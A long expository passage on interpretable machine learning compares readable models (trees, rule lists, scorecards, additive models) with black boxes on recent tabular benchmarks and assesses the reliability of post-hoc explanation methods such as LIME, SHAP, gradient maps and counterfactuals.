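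A *decision tree* is a series of yes-or-no questions with a prediction at the end of each path. CART, which Breiman helped develop in 1984, builds the tree greedily, choosing whichever question is most useful at each step. Suppose two drugs are safe if patients take both or neither, but dangerous if they take only one. Neither question helps on its own, so CART may leave both out, although a tree with two levels of questions would predict perfectly. Newer programs search for the best small tree as a whole. This search is hard in the worst case, but Rudin reports that it now takes seconds or minutes even for large datasets, and that programs can list all the good small trees for a dataset.

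A *rule list* is a tree with a single long branch. Rudin gives an example that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. According to Rudin, this list is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary program used by courts, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms contain at least one error.

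A *scorecard* like CURB-65 is an additive model in which each curve is a single step worth a whole number of points. Doctors traditionally chose the points by judgement or by rounding regression weights. A program can instead search for the features, cut-offs and points that work best together. Rudin says scorecards built this way match the accuracy of black boxes in many applications.

### The asthma curve

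In the 1990s a group of American researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. A neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a separate program that learned readable rules from the same data had found that patients with asthma were *less* likely to die, although doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. These patients died less often because hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well.

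The rule was true of the records, so a held-out test would have confirmed it. It would have failed only when a hospital used it to decide who should go home, because patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that protected them. The network had probably found the same pattern, and the researchers could have corrected for asthma. But they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed, so they chose logistic regression, although it was much less accurate.

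Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They fitted an additive model with two-feature terms to the records of 14,199 patients. It reached an AUC of about 0.86, slightly better than a random forest (an average of many decision trees) at 0.85 and logistic regression at 0.84. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, but now doctors could see by how much, and they could set the term to zero or replace it with a value that reflected what they knew. Removing asthma from the data before training would have been less reliable, because the curves for related features, such as breathing problems, could have absorbed part of the effect.

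This is probably the best example of people using a model's reasons to find an error that a test could not. The pattern would have appeared at any hospital that treated asthma properly, so even data from another site would have confirmed it. The discovery depended on a familiar feature and on readers who knew that the curve pointed the wrong way. A similar error in an obscure blood test might have gone unnoticed, even in a readable model.

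### Whether accuracy needs complexity

Breiman thought that accuracy generally requires complexity. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. The researchers who chose logistic regression for pneumonia had faced the same conflict between interpretability and accuracy.

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, at least when the data consist of meaningful features such as age or blood pressure. The American defence research agency DARPA had illustrated the supposed trade-off with a graph, which Rudin points out was not based on any data. In Rudin's view, Breiman compared complex models with readable models that were too weak. Linear models are too rigid, and the B that Breiman gave trees for prediction should apply only to trees built by CART, which can fail to find a good tree even when one exists.

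Rudin's other argument comes from a project to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using electrical records going back to the 1880s and notes typed by dispatchers. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But power engineers could read a logistic regression and tell the team where the data were wrong, and correcting those errors improved accuracy significantly. According to Rudin, the most accurate models the team ever found were sparse, which suggests that using a readable model to clean the data and then training a black box on the result would not have done better.

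*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often had more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones across a well-known collection of datasets. Supporters of simple models and supporters of complex ones can both use this figure, since losing up to a tenth of the predictive power may be unimportant for advertising but very important for cancer.

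### Why noise leaves room for simple models

Rudin also has a theoretical argument, which turns Breiman's Rashomon effect against his claim about complexity. If *f*\* is the most accurate model in a class, the Rashomon set contains every model *f* in the class that satisfies

error(*f*) ≤ error(*f*\*) + ε

where ε is the loss of accuracy that the user will accept. If this set is very large, it probably contains something simple.

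Noise makes the set larger because it shrinks the differences in error between models. Suppose the best possible model is wrong with probability ρ on every case, because the outcome depends partly on chance. Another model makes the opposite prediction on a share *q* of the cases. On those cases it is right with probability ρ instead of 1 − ρ, so its overall error is higher by *q*(1 − 2ρ).

| Error of the best model (ρ) | Extra error from disagreeing on 10% of cases | Disagreement allowed if ε is 2 points |
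|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 points | 2% of cases |
| 20% | 6 points | 3.3% |
| 40% | 2 points | 10% |
| 45% | 1 point | 20% |

With 1,000 equally common types of case, a model can disagree with the best model on up to 2% of them in more than 10⁴¹ ways, and on up to 10% in more than 10¹³⁹ ways. Noise also makes flexible models overfit, which pushes researchers towards simpler classes of model.

A large number of good models guarantees a simple one among them only if simple models lie close to complex ones. If every complex model has a simple one within some distance δ, and the Rashomon set includes everything within δ of some member, then the set must contain a simple model. If it includes several such neighbourhoods that don't overlap, it contains several simple models.

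The thousand weak features are a case where this condition fails. If the classes differ by only 0.03 standard deviations on each feature, the outcome is very noisy, and even the best model has an AUC of 0.75 and an accuracy of 68%. But the best model with ten features has an AUC of only 0.53. There may be an enormous number of nearly-best models, but none is short. Noise therefore helps only if a few features, or a few curves, contain most of the information.

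Rudin excludes image recognition and language from the argument because their outcomes have little noise. A picture of a chair is always a picture of a chair, so every case on which a model disagrees with the best one is simply an error. Such problems also fail the other condition, since no short rule about individual pixels comes close to recognising a chair. (Rudin thinks that some forms of interpretability are possible for images without a loss of accuracy, but they require a different kind of model, for example one that compares a new image with past cases.)

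Predicting a patient's future from an X-ray falls between these categories, because the outcome, such as a heart attack in the next ten years, is very noisy but the features are pixels. The Rashomon set may be huge, but the argument still gives no reason to expect that it contains a readable model of the pixels. So the heart-disease network's modest AUC is not evidence that a scorecard could replace it.

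### What the benchmarks show

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned every model, which took 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. This fairly weak claim rules out only the view that an interpretable model must always be less accurate.

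Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, measured the average difference. They examined 1,053 datasets, kept the 51 that best represented real prediction problems, and ranked 16 kinds of model by *Elo*, the rating system used in chess. Each dataset works like a tournament in which every model plays every other, and the more accurate model wins. A model rated *d* points above another should win with probability

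1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. Erickson and colleagues also reported, for each model, how much lower the best model's error was on each dataset, averaged across datasets. The last column below shows the AUC this gap would give the model on an imaginary dataset where the best model scores 0.900.

| Model, tuned and ensembled | Elo | Chance of beating explainable boosting | Average gap to the best model | AUC if the best is 0.900 |
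|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1569 | 83% | 6.4% | 0.893 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 80% | 8.3% | 0.891 |
| Explainable boosting | 1292 | – | 14.4% | 0.883 |
| Random forest | 1201 | 37% | 14.9% | 0.882 |
| Linear | 919 | 10% | 30.6% | 0.856 |

LightGBM should therefore beat explainable boosting on four datasets out of five, but typically by less than 0.01 of AUC. Explainable boosting has a much larger advantage over linear models and also usually beats random forests, which are a standard black box. (The AUC column is only a guide, because the gaps are averages over very different datasets and several measures of error.)

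"Tuned and ensembled" means the researchers tried up to 201 settings for each kind of model and combined the versions that worked best together. At default settings, explainable boosting scored 1202 and LightGBM 1206, practically a tie. Tuning and ensembling added 326 points to LightGBM's score but only 90 to explainable boosting's. A hospital without specialists to do this work might therefore see no difference between the two.

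Boosted trees are no longer the strongest competitors to models with built-in reasons. A *tabular foundation model* is a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of datasets, many of them artificial. Given a new table in which some outcomes are known, it predicts the rest without further training. According to the website Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, the top four single models on version 0.1.4 of the TabArena leaderboard are all of this type. Prior Labs, which developed one of them, reports in *TabPFN-3* (2026) that the model was trained only on artificial data and beats tuned and ensembled boosted trees more than 80% of the time. A version that does more computation for each prediction wins more than 93% of the time.

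An 80% win rate against boosted trees puts TabPFN-3 about 240 Elo points above them. If Elo differences add up as they should, TabPFN-3 is about 480 points above explainable boosting and would beat it on about 94% of datasets. Newer models have already overtaken TabPFN-3. *Tabular Models Benchmark* (Kalelioğlu, 2026) ranks 13 models on 19 datasets and puts LimiX-2 first, followed by Kumo-Tabular and TabPFN-3.5. It also ranks logistic regression slightly ahead of XGBoost, which is very different from the TabArena results and shows how much a ranking can depend on the choice of datasets and settings.

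These results contradict Rudin's claim, in the 2025 essay on Breiman, that neural networks had made no progress on many noisy problems and could not do so. Neural networks now win on most tabular datasets. The Rashomon argument holds up better, because it implies small losses in accuracy rather than none, and the margin between explainable boosting and LightGBM was small. Measuring the margin between explainable boosting and the newest networks would be a better test.

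The networks may also be more complex than they need to be. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) replaced half the layers in each of eight such networks with a simple linear step and tested them on 171 datasets. The median AUC fell by at most 0.002. With half its layers replaced, TabFM still outperformed tuned boosted trees and all the other networks at full depth. When the researchers kept only one layer, the networks of the more common design had their largest average drop in performance on monks-2, a dataset whose outcome follows a logical rule without noise. This fits the Rashomon argument, which implies that simplification should reduce accuracy most on such data, though one dataset is weak evidence. Even the one-layer networks are not readable, because a single layer contains far more numbers than a person could follow.

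### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a readable model. In TabArena, the trade-off is substantial for linear regression but small for additive models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) uses an even broader definition, which includes a method that has no formula to read and predicts from the most similar past cases.

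Researchers also disagree because some count wins and others measure margins. A model that loses on every dataset by 0.001 of AUC would have a very low Elo rating but be adequate for most purposes. The same results can therefore show that additive models are competitive, as Kruschel and colleagues emphasise, and that they usually lose, as they do in the TabArena ranking.

The type of outcome also matters. Billa and colleagues compared 16 readable methods, and no black boxes, on 216 datasets. When the outcome was a number, such as a price, explainable boosting and symbolic regression (a search for a short formula) were consistently among the best. For yes-or-no outcomes, the methods' scores overlapped too much to give a stable ranking. One would expect roughly this result from large Rashomon sets, although yes-or-no outcomes also give a test less information for telling models apart. Methods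 that search for very compact models also took significantly longer to train.

All these benchmarks give every method the same fixed table, so they leave out the benefit Rudin observed in New York of being able to read a model, find an error in the data and start again. TabArena also leaves out distribution shift for now and includes only datasets for which a random split into training and test cases makes sense. It therefore measures how much accuracy a readable model loses in the conditions where reasons are least useful. Avoiding one failure like that of the pneumonia network that detected the hospital would outweigh a loss of 0.01 many times over, but none of these benchmarks measures how often readable models prevent such failures.

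### Kidneys, and passing hard cases to a black box

A study of kidney transplants shows where models with built-in reasons lose accuracy in one application. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States are never transplanted. Coordinators offer each kidney to patients in a fixed order of priority, and it deteriorates while they wait for someone to accept it. They can skip part of the queue to place it faster, but this is unfair to the patients they pass over.

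Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, trained models to predict whether anyone would accept a kidney within its first 100 offers. If that probability is *p*, keeping to the queue has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, and skipping it has an expected loss of *βp*, where *β* is the weight given to unfairness. The two losses are equal when *p* = 1/(1 + *β*), so with the researchers' choice of *β* = 0.5, skipping the queue is better when *p* is below two thirds.

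They used two sets of readable rules, one from a CART tree and the other made up of 80 rules from a random forest. Each rule had a 99% confidence interval for *p*, and was used to decide a case only if the whole interval was on one side of two thirds. If the two sets gave conflicting decisions, or neither gave one, the case went to XGBoost, which stood in for a human expert. The table gives the results for 21,574 test kidneys.

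| Which rules decided | Share of kidneys | Average cost, readable rules | Average cost, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets, in agreement | 79.4% | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| Only the tree | 7.8% | 0.287 | 0.224 |
| Only the forest's rules | 6.4% | 0.267 | 0.222 |
| Neither, or they conflicted | 6.5% | – | 0.202 |

Altogether, readable rules decided 93.5% of the cases, and the average cost was 0.143, or 9.1% higher than with XGBoost alone. Cases that only one set of rules could decide caused about two thirds of the increase. If those cases had also gone to XGBoost, readable rules would still have decided 79.4% of the cases, and by these figures the average cost would have been about 3% higher than with XGBoost alone.

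The test data included 2,738 kidneys of reasonable quality that hospitals had discarded. XGBoost would have marked 2,079 of them for faster placement, while the readable system, whose cost was 9.1% higher, would have marked 1,920. That is 159 fewer chances of a transplant, although a marked kidney might still have gone unused.

In return, people could review 113 rules instead of 21,574 decisions. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent check the rules against medical research. It proposed keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and reversing 8. Six of those eight concerned donors with acute kidney injury. Hospitals often reject these donors' kidneys, although recent studies suggest that selected ones can work well. As with asthma, the readable rules revealed a past practice that a model shouldn't necessarily continue. This also makes the 9.1% harder to interpret, because the study used hospitals'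 past decisions as its baseline. But no doctor has confirmed the agent's proposals, and the researchers present the audit only as a demonstration.

*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) gives a general method for such hybrids. Each path through the tree ends in a yes, a no or a referral to the black box. The method minimises *R* + *λU*, where *R* is the share of wrong predictions, *U* is the share of cases referred to the black box, and *λ* is the penalty for each referral. Suppose a path contains 100 cases, of which the tree gets 20 wrong and the black box 12. If *λ* is 0.05, referring them gives a total of 12 + 0.05 × 100 = 17, which is better than 20. If *λ* is 0.10, the total is 22, so it is better to use the tree's own prediction.

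Schwartz and colleagues compared three ways of building such trees, including one that searches for the best tree as a whole. On 15 real datasets, their average errors differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. So a team can usually build an ordinary CART tree and decide afterwards which paths to send to the black box. The exceptions are problems where the black box is much better on some kinds of cases than on others.

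People can always read why a hybrid passed a case on. But it passes on the difficult cases, for which a patient or doctor may most want a reason, and they get only a prediction. In the kidney study, difficult cases were concentrated among kidneys of middling quality, while the rules agreed on almost all of the very good and very bad ones. Readable rules for 93.5% of decisions may therefore cover a much smaller share of the decisions that anyone would dispute.

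### When a readable curve misleads

People can read every part of an additive model and still misunderstand it, especially when features are correlated. Urea and creatinine, for example, both rise in the blood when the kidneys fail. Suppose that in some hospital's records the two are always equal, once converted to the same scale. Then these three formulas make identical predictions for every patient:

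- 0.5 × urea + 0.5 × creatinine
- 1.0 × urea
- 2.0 × urea − 1.0 × creatinine

A reader of the last formula would conclude that creatinine protects people. The formulas also give different predictions for a patient with high creatinine and normal urea, so the choice between them matters if a distribution shift brings in such patients. Real features are rarely identical, but Zhang and colleagues show that the same thing can happen when one feature's curve is close to a combination of others. In an artificial dataset, the outcome depended directly on features 1, 5 and 6. A model using those three had an average error of 0.528. Replacing feature 5 with feature 3 raised the error only to 0.539, because feature 5 was mostly a function of feature 3.

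Terms that combine two features cause a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues give the example min(*x*₁, *x*₂) − 0.1*x*₁ − 0.1*x*₂. Raising both features by 1 raises the outcome by 0.8, because the joint term adds 1 and the individual terms subtract only 0.2. Someone who looked only at the individual curves for *x*₁ and *x*₂ would expect the outcome to fall, because both curves slope downward. Penalising correlation between the curves during training doesn't fully solve the problem, because the curves can still depend on each other in more complicated ways.

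As a remedy, they favour showing experts several nearly-best models instead of one. If creatinine raises the risk in some of them and lowers it in others, the data don't settle its role, and the experts know not to trust any single curve. This uses the Rashomon set for almost the opposite purpose to Rudin's. When there are many good models, a simple one is more likely to exist, but its reasons are less likely to be the right ones.

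The names of the features can mislead as well. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth discusses a well-known diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, and either can make a pavement wet and slippery. The diagram seems easy to understand largely because of the words on it. The calculation would be the same if the variables were called X₁ to X₅, and nothing in the mathematics makes the variable labelled "rain" correspond to rain. Commenters on the essay accept that learned models of this kind and neural networks differ mostly in degree, though one calls the title too strong.

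The objection is weaker for measurements such as age, because people recorded them under those names and can check them. But a recorded feature can stand for more than its name suggests. In the pneumonia records, "asthma" also meant that the patient received intensive care quickly. One of the kidney rules groups donors who have a good quality score with donors whose score is missing. Another uses a height below 65 cm, which Pollack and colleagues suspect stands in for an age below two.

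Learned features are more vulnerable, because their names may not match what the network detects. Schwartz and colleagues also tested their trees on photographs of 200 bird species, using a network that first converts each picture into concepts with familiar names, such as wing colour. A tree with eight levels of questions about these concepts was as accurate as a comparable system that used a small neural network instead of the tree, and it classified 57% of the pictures without help from a black box. People can read every question in the tree, but a neural network answers them, and it may have learned to recognise a "yellow wing" from the background in which yellow-winged birds usually appear. To find out, someone would have to show it the same bird against a different background.

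## Reasons reconstructed after the prediction

One way to test a network is to show it the same bird against a different background and record how the output changes. Many post-hoc explanation methods run such experiments automatically on a trained model and summarize the results as a list of numbers, a picture or a sentence. This doesn't change the model, so its accuracy stays the same. But unlike the curves of an additive model, the explanation may describe the model's computation badly.

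### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to altered copies of one case. It needs a trained model, the case, and a way of dividing the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of a photograph. It then takes four steps:

1. Make many copies of the case, say 5,000, and remove a random selection of parts from each. In a photograph, this means turning patches grey.
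2. Run the model on every copy and record its score.
3. Give each copy a weight of e^(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is its distance from the original and *σ* sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Find the weighted sum of at most *K* parts that best matches the recorded scores, with errors on the nearest copies counting most.

The output is a list of up to *K* parts, each with a positive or negative number. If a model has diagnosed a patient with flu, the list might show sneezing and headache counting for the diagnosis and a lack of fatigue counting against it.

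A LIME explanation applies only near the one case it explains, and it can mention only the parts of the input that the user chose at the start. Ribeiro and colleagues note, for example, that no list of image patches could explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro". The explanation also depends on which altered copies of the input LIME randomly generates. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

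### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed a formula from game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In their method, SHAP, the features are the players and the payoff is the difference between this prediction and the average one. SHAP needs a model, a case and some reference data, and it returns one number per feature, called an *attribution*. For feature *i*, the attribution is

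φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature *i*. The last bracket is the change in the prediction when feature *i* is added to S. The fraction is the share of all possible feature orders in which the features in S, and no others, come before *i*. So the attribution is the average change in the prediction from adding the feature, over all possible orders. Most models can't run with features missing, so the program fills the gaps with values from the reference data and averages the results.

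Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only way of dividing a prediction among its features that has three properties. The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. A missing feature gets zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, that feature's attribution doesn't fall.

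With 30 features, the formula covers about a billion sets, so programs usually approximate it. One approximation works like LIME but gives the most weight to copies that keep almost all or almost none of the features. With ten features, a copy that keeps one of them gets 70 times the weight of a copy that keeps five.

These properties don't guarantee that a reader can recover the model's rule. Suppose one credit model adds 10 points only if an applicant has both a high income and long job tenure, while another adds 5 points for each. The reference applicant has a low income and short job tenure.

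| What the applicant has | All-or-nothing model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| High income only | 0 | 5 |
| Long tenure only | 0 | 5 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

For an applicant who has both the income and the tenure, income adds nothing in the all-or-nothing model if it is counted before tenure and 10 points if it is counted after, so its attribution is the average, (0 + 10)/2 = 5. Tenure also gets 5. In the additive model, each feature adds 5 points in either order, so the two explanations are identical. But if the applicant changes jobs and loses the tenure, the score falls by 10 points in the all-or-nothing model and by only 5 in the additive model.

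The attributions also depend on the reference applicants. If half of them have a high income and half, independently, have a long tenure, the all-or-nothing model's average score is 2.5, and each feature gets 3.75 instead of 5.

When features are correlated, the explanation also depends on how missing values are filled in. Suppose again that urea and creatinine are always equal in a hospital's records, that a model uses only urea, and that a patient's high urea raises the score 6 points above the average. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by averaging over cases that match the known features. Knowing creatinine is then as good as knowing urea, so each gets 3 points, and a reader would conclude that the model uses creatinine. The usual approximation fills in each missing value independently of the known ones. It correctly gives urea all 6 points, but only by running the model on patients with high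 urea and normal creatinine, who don't exist in the records.

### Gradient maps for images

A *gradient map* shows, for each pixel in an image, how much a network's score for a class would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. A program works backwards through the network's operations to find these rates of change, then colours the image accordingly. *SmoothGrad* averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image, which makes the result less speckled. *Grad-CAM* measures the effect of the network's last set of image features rather than the pixels, and highlights broad regions.

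A plain gradient can miss a pixel that matters. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 1 as a pixel's brightness goes from 0 to 0.2, and then stays at 1. At a brightness of 0.8, a slight change has no effect, so the gradient is zero even though the pixel produced the whole score. *Integrated gradients*, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with this by fading the image in from a baseline, usually a black image, and averaging the gradient along the way:

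attribution of pixel *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*b* + α(*x* − *b*))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

Here *x* is the image, *b* the baseline and *f* the network's score. In the example, the gradient is 5 for the first quarter of the path and 0 for the rest, an average of 1.25. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 1, the whole score. As with SHAP, the attributions always add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. But with a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the image always gets an attribution of zero, no matter how much the network relies on it being black. This is a problem for X-rays, where air in the lungs looks dark.

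### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* states the smallest change to a case that would have changed the outcome, for example "You would have got the loan if your income had been €2,000 a month higher." *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) discusses such statements as a way for people to understand automated decisions, contest them and get a different result next time. To produce one, a program searches for the smallest change to the case that makes the model give the desired outcome.

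Counterfactuals can distinguish the two credit models. Suppose the bank lends to anyone who gets at least 5 of the points. An applicant with both advantages would be refused the loan under the all-or-nothing model if they lost either one, but under the additive model only if they lost both.

The smallest change that would flip a prediction depends on how the size of a change is measured. Suppose a bank gives 2 points for every €1,000 of monthly income and 1 point for every year in the job, and an applicant is 4 points short. Another €2,000 a month or another four years in the job would be enough, but the model doesn't determine which change is smaller. In image networks, the smallest change that flips the outcome is often an adversarial example, in which people can't see any difference. Researchers studying race in X-rays avoided this problem by using an image generator to produce only realistic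 images, in which doctors could often see what had changed.

### Whether the map depends on the network

People tend to judge a heat map by whether it highlights something sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that this can be badly misleading. They took trained image networks and replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, until none of the learned weights remained. A map that describes what the network learned should change completely. They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels, which memorised more than 95% of their training labels but could only guess on new images.

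| Type of map | With random weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes |
| Integrated gradients | The object's outline remains, but positive and negative values are scrambled | The outline remains, but many signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes somewhat, but still highlights most of the object |

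*Guided backpropagation* is a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives sharper pictures. Those pictures closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the network. The outline in integrated gradients has a similar source, because the formula multiplies the gradient by the image. A doctor who saw the outline of a heart in such a map could easily think the network had recognised the heart.

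Later work has qualified these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the task. When an image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the test. In a photograph of a single bird, a map has little to highlight besides the bird, so maps of very different networks may look alike. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. Passing it is not strong evidence for a method either, since a map can change with the weights and still describe them wrongly.

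### What an attribution leaves open

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, cite earlier evidence that explanation methods routinely disagree about which features drive a prediction. The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they answer different questions. For the applicant with a high income and a long tenure, a gradient method would give both features zero, because a slightly higher income is still a high income. SHAP gives each feature 5, and a counterfactual shows that losing either one would remove all 10 points. Users can be misled if they read one method's result as the answer to another method's question.

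Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a feature's attribution need not show how the model behaves near the case being explained. Their main theorem covers every method with two properties, including SHAP and integrated gradients. First, the attributions must add up to the difference between the model's prediction and a baseline prediction. Second, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each attribution must depend only on that feature's function. If the class of models is flexible enough to include functions made of a few straight pieces, then for any attribution and any behaviour near the case, some model in the class has both.

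Suppose a model scores applicants on income alone. It gives an applicant who earns €50,000 a score of 60, and the average score is 50, so the attribution of income has to be 10. But the score could be rising steeply, falling steeply or flat at €50,000, as long as the rest of the curve keeps the average at 50. An applicant who took the positive attribution as advice to earn more might lower their score.

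So no rule for reading such attributions is guaranteed to beat guessing. Suppose a user wants to detect models in which a higher income lowers the score. Across all the models the user might face, a rule's lowest rate of correct detections can be no higher than its highest rate of false alarms, and flipping a coin does equally well. The theorem concerns worst cases, so it doesn't establish how often this problem arises in real networks.

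Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They varied one feature of a case at a time and recorded whether raising it raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. Predictions of these results based on SHAP and integrated gradients were little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on the images. The image result deserves less weight because the test treated single pixels as features, and few people would use a saliency map to learn about one pixel.

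Their alternative is to test the model directly by changing the feature and watching the output. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature does, and the user wants to know whether a change of up to 0.05 in the feature can move the output by 0.01. If it can, each random change has a 40% chance of revealing the effect, so five changes have a 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92% chance. The number of runs needed grows quickly if several features may have to change together. Ten pixels take about 20,000 runs of the model, and twenty would take about 200 million. A person can avoid this by treating a whole watermark as one feature, but only if they already suspect it is there.

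*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which comes from the Rashomon effect. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete. The proof is a few lines long, and the proof checker Lean has verified it. With the kidney measurements, one good model may rely mostly on urea and an equally good one mostly on creatinine. A faithful ranking has to put urea first for one model and creatinine first for the other, so it can change when the hospital retrains. A ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about one of the models or leave the two features tied. A tie is probably the most honest answer for someone who wants to know about the disease rather than the model.

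### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

Selbæk and Hammer proposed testing faithfulness directly by reconstructing a model's predictions from the explanation alone and measuring how close they come to the real ones. They applied the test to SHAP, LIME and two methods that draw one curve per feature. A *partial dependence plot* (PDP) shows what the average prediction would be if every case had a given value of the feature. *Accumulated local effects* (ALE) instead adds up the changes in the prediction over many narrow ranges of the feature, which avoids unrealistic combinations such as high urea with normal creatinine.

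SHAP and LIME produce attributions for single cases, so Selbæk and Hammer had to turn these into curves. For each feature, they sorted the cases into 20 groups by the feature's value, averaged its attributions within each group, and joined the averages with straight lines. To predict a new case, they read the height of each curve at the case's value for that feature and added the heights, much as a person would with an additive model. They fitted only the overall level, so a bad explanation could not get a good score through extra fitting.

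The experiment used 13 real datasets, four kinds of model (random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines) and 20 random splits into training and test cases. The score is R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the rebuilt predictions reproduce. A perfect copy scores 1, always predicting the model's average output scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

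| Method | R² | R² with each curve's values shuffled | R² with each curve rescaled to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.80 | −0.42 | 0.82 |
| ALE | 0.71 | −0.74 | 0.81 |
| PDP | 0.70 | −0.65 | 0.81 |
| LIME | 0.54 | −0.22 | 0.76 |

The score collapsed after shuffling, which shows that it depends on the content of the explanation. SHAP beat PDP on 12 of the 13 datasets, while ALE and PDP were too close to separate. LIME came last mainly because it shrinks its weights towards zero to keep them stable, so its curves were too flat. Rescaling them recovered most of the loss. Grouping into curves did not explain SHAP's lead, since grouping the model's own predictions the same way, without any explanation, gave worse results than SHAP, ALE or PDP.

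SHAP's lead over PDP came from correlated features. Selbæk and Hammer proved that when features are independent, adding up the PDP curves gives the best additive summary of a model. On five artificial datasets with independent features, SHAP was slightly worse than PDP on all five, by 0.005 on average. Real features are nearly always correlated, and a PDP then includes predictions for cases that rarely occur. A large improvement from rescaling is a sign of this problem. Rescaling barely helped when features were independent, but it improved the PDP reconstruction of neural networks by 59% when the correlation between features was 0.85.

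SHAP's success here is compatible with its near-random performance in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments because the tests measured different things. A single attribution is one point on a curve and doesn't show the slope there. Selbæk and Hammer had hundreds of points for each feature, which together trace the curve. In the one-feature model of income, plotting the attributions of many applicants would reproduce the model exactly. An auditor with thousands of explanations can therefore learn much more from SHAP than an applicant with one.

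Selbæk and Hammer also tested the metrics that researchers use to judge explanations. They damaged explanations by adding noise to the curves or shuffling their values, measuring the noise in units of each curve's own variation. They then counted how often the intact version scored higher on each metric. Random guessing would favor the intact version half the time.

| Metric | What it measures | Mild noise (0.5) | Strong noise (2) | Shuffled |
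|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether removing features changes the output as much as their attributions imply | 94% | 99% | 99.8% |
| Rebuilt predictions | How well the explanation reproduces the model | 93% | 98% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | How little the explanation changes when the case changes slightly | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | Whether small random changes alter the output as the attributions imply | 76% | 96% | 35% |
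| Sparseness | How unequal the attributions are | 37% | 36% | 29% |
| Complexity | How few features share most of the attribution | 34% | 34% | 28% |

Infidelity usually scored a shuffled explanation better than the intact one, and sparseness and complexity usually scored any damaged explanation better. Noise makes a few features look important by accident, and sparseness and complexity favour explanations that concentrate on a few features. A team that chose its explanation method by sparseness might therefore choose the noisiest one. Max-sensitivity did well, but it would also give a perfect score to an explanation that was the same for every case. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their own metric was no better than faithfulness correlation, and the test may slightly favour their metric because the damage is applied to curves rather than individual attributions. They also left out one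 dataset on which the PDP reconstruction of a support vector machine failed badly enough to dominate the averages.

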